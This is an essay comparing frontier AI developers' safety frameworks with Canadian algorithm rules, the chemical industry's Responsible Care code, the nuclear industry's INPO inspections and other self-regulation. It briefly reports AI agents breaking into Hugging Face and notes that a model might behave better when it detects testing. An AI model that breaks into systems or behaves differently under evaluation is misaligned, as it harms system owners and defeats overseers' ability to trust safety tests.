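Canada's and Anthropic's procedures both allow a risky system to go ahead. A Canadian department can proceed with even a Level IV system if it has the ministers' permission, while Anthropic needs permission only from its own governing bodies. A Canadian who loses a benefit can also appeal that decision in whatever way the law provides, but nobody outside Anthropic can appeal against a Risk Report.

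The biggest difference is who can change the rules. A department can answer Canada's questionnaire in its own favor, but it can't change the questions. Central government reviews the directive every two years, and its chief information officer can request an earlier review, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its own policy five times between February and July 2026.

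Canada's system is less independent than it may look in the table, because a department can choose another government employee or a contractor as its expert reviewer. The two older industries below show how much it matters who does the checking.

### Responsible Care: a voluntary code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole industry because most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

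In 1989 the main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

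In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, which publishes the figures. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they expected for its size and type of production.

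Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but it was non-members whose improvement sped up after 1990.

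King and Lenox suggest that membership made careless companies look the same from outside as careful ones, so the careless ones faced less pressure to improve. Later research on data up to 2001 also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an accident damages a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

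King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes usually have an outside threat to discipline members and an impartial check on compliance. Responsible Care did add outside checks, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 member facilities that undergo third-party audits. Preliminary research found no clear change in how fast members cut emissions after outside certification began in 2005, so audits alone may not be enough.

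Frontier safety frameworks closely resemble the early Responsible Care codes, since developers choose their own thresholds and judge their own progress. But there are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, which makes it harder for a careless one to hide. The frameworks' effects are also harder to measure. King and Lenox could measure pollution every year, while the catastrophes that AI frameworks are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. A similar study of AI developers could count near misses, but it would need reliable public data on them.

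### INPO: inspection by peers, with a regulator behind them

American nuclear companies built a much stronger system. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the companies gave INPO real authority because they recognised that one company's conduct affected them all.

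The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. It found four parts that reinforced one another:

1. About 20 inspectors visited each site every two years, some of them borrowed from other nuclear companies. They spent two weeks there and watched staff respond to simulated problems.
2. INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president revealed every grade to the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room. If a site got a 4, its chief executive had to explain why on the spot.
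3. The companies' shared insurer could see the grades, and it charged less to cover the best sites. A company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.
4. INPO told the regulator about serious problems, and the regulator could shut a plant down.

INPO also monitors plants between visits. When it finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement", as one of its executives explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

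The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the regulator worked together. Starting in 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and more letters. The regulator then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

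INPO took years to become this powerful. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. Emergency shutdowns have since become much rarer, and the National Commission gave INPO part of the credit. Nobody can measure INPO's contribution the way King and Lenox measured Responsible Care's, because every American company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and the regulator was inspecting the same plants.

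In Bovens's terms, INPO is a forum with strong powers, but it serves the industry and the regulator more than the public. People who live near a plant can't see its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

The National Commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO. Nuclear companies used a small number of known designs at fixed sites, whereas oil companies used more varied technology, feared revealing trade secrets to competitors and worried about antitrust law. All of these problems apply to AI developers too. OpenAI would be unlikely to welcome inspectors on loan from Google, and models change so quickly that an inspector's knowledge might be out of date within a year.

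INPO now has trouble recruiting new reactor companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO had developed for larger reactors. Meanwhile, the regulator planned to inspect plants less often, partly because it trusted the industry's own safety culture. Even a successful voluntary system can weaken if new companies stay out and the regulator reduces its oversight.

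### Six conditions for spread

These two industries and the earlier campaigns over government algorithms suggest six conditions that help an accountability norm spread. Most of these conditions favour norms that require documents over norms that impose costly limits.

Campaigners do better when they can point to identifiable victims. The Houston teachers and the Dutch parents could say exactly what had happened to them, but nobody can show that delaying a particular AI model would save them from a future attack. This hardly affects demands for documents, which regulators and researchers want anyway, but it makes limits on AI models harder to win. Customers waiting for a new model know what they would lose from a delay, while the people it might protect don't know who they are. A frightening near miss can sometimes make up for the lack of victims, as when the Three Mile Island accident, which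 killed nobody, led the nuclear industry to create INPO.

Norms also spread when a powerful buyer or regulator insists on them. Federal purchasing rules and the new frontier laws show that such pressure clearly helps documentation spread. Its effect on limits is mixed. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop two of its restrictions, while the Commerce Department made the company withdraw two models. By contrast, the regulator and the insurer behind INPO both wanted fewer accidents.

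Documentation also spreads more easily because a company can start small, with a two-page model card that it adds to later. Delaying releases has no comparably small first step, because even a month may give a competitor the lead. A small step can also make the larger one less likely, and Responsible Care had this effect if it reduced pressure on the companies that joined.

Outsiders can easily check whether a developer published a system card when it released a model. To check whether the developer kept to a limit, they would have to know what its private tests showed and whether its managers had considered delaying the release. Canada's directive reserves the government's right to have outside parties audit proprietary software that departments use. Frontier developers offer much less access. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve company frameworks a score of zero for involving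 even an internal auditor. California's yearly summary of incidents will give the public far less detail than the factory-by-factory data that King and Lenox used.

Having few adopters also helps, because they can watch one another. INPO's members could fit in one room, while Responsible Care had 130 members in 1990 in an industry of about 1,500 firms. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and each can immediately see what the others publish. This helps spread the practice of publishing documents, and it could help spread limits if the companies used it to hold each other to a high standard. So far, several have instead included exceptions that apply if a competitor is less careful. The companies may also be unable to punish one another. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties an industry can impose on its members, and a court might treat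 an agreement to delay products as a cartel.

The last condition is that companies lose little business by complying. Developers rarely lose customers by publishing a safety report, as long as they can leave out trade secrets. They might lose customers through a long delay, which is the basis of Anthropic's argument that one company can't safely stop alone. Nuclear companies faced less of this risk because regulation limited competition between them. Preventing accidents also saved them money. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Some AI safeguards may also pay for themselves by making a product more reliable, but a delay to prevent an unlikely catastrophe usually won't.

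### The case for spread and the case against

Despite these obstacles, there are good reasons to expect costly limits to spread eventually. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so a large developer can't easily avoid them all. There are also few frontier developers. Incidents can change opinions quickly. The nuclear industry founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island, and California proposed emergency shutdown powers four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

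But those laws mostly require what leading developers were already doing, and the oil industry shows that laws based on industry practice can spread weak standards. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for drilling while also lobbying for oil companies. An industry representative told the National Commission that its standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", yet the federal government had adopted many of them as regulations. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, there were no meaningful federal rules on testing the cement used to seal a well.

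Incidents don't always lead to restraint either. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies had reason to fear that the public would shut them down. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about two months after its agents' break-in.

International rivalry is probably the most serious obstacle to limits on frontier AI. Chinese AI developers can compete with American ones almost anywhere, whereas a nuclear power company in Pennsylvania can't lose its customers to a foreign reactor. An American AI company that delayed a model for six months might lose business to DeepSeek or Alibaba without making the world much safer.

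Governments can still impose limits despite rivalry. The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers models there, wherever it is based. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models even though the United States was competing with China. A government can limit several competitors at once, so it is more likely to impose a delay than a company is to choose one.

Even a government needs some way to decide when a delay is justified, and tests of AI models often don't provide one. If a model does something disastrous once in every 10,000 attempts at a task, a developer that runs 1,000 independent tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The model might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

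Aviation regulators have a clearer standard for acceptable risk than AI developers do. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying, according to Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They found no AI developer that had stated how much risk it would accept in such terms. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, doubts that anyone could calculate a comparable figure for AI yet, because there is no long record of accidents to base it on. Navaie also checked ten AI safety papers and found that none cited an independent test of its main claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person, but it suggests that outside checking is uncommon even among researchers.

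INPO's inspectors graded nuclear plants on things they could observe, such as training, maintenance and how staff dealt with known problems, so they didn't need to calculate the chance of a meltdown. Inspectors at an AI company could similarly check whether it ran its tests on time, protected its model weights and monitored its agents. They could recommend a delay if the company had neglected this work, but a delay would be harder to justify if the company had done everything properly and still couldn't tell whether its model was dangerous.

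The remaining objection is that AI companies judge themselves, and self-assessment has gone badly elsewhere. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. In 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged their mortgage investments, the commission's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

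INPO shows that an industry can judge itself more strictly if the inspectors come from outside the company and a regulator can act on what they find. AI developers would probably need independent inspectors, because they compete too closely to admit one another's staff. If the legislature adopts California's November 2026 recommendations on auditors and emergency shutdowns, the state will have a similar system, and imposing a costly limit on OpenAI or Anthropic will be much easier. A Chinese developer that does no business in California could still ignore it.
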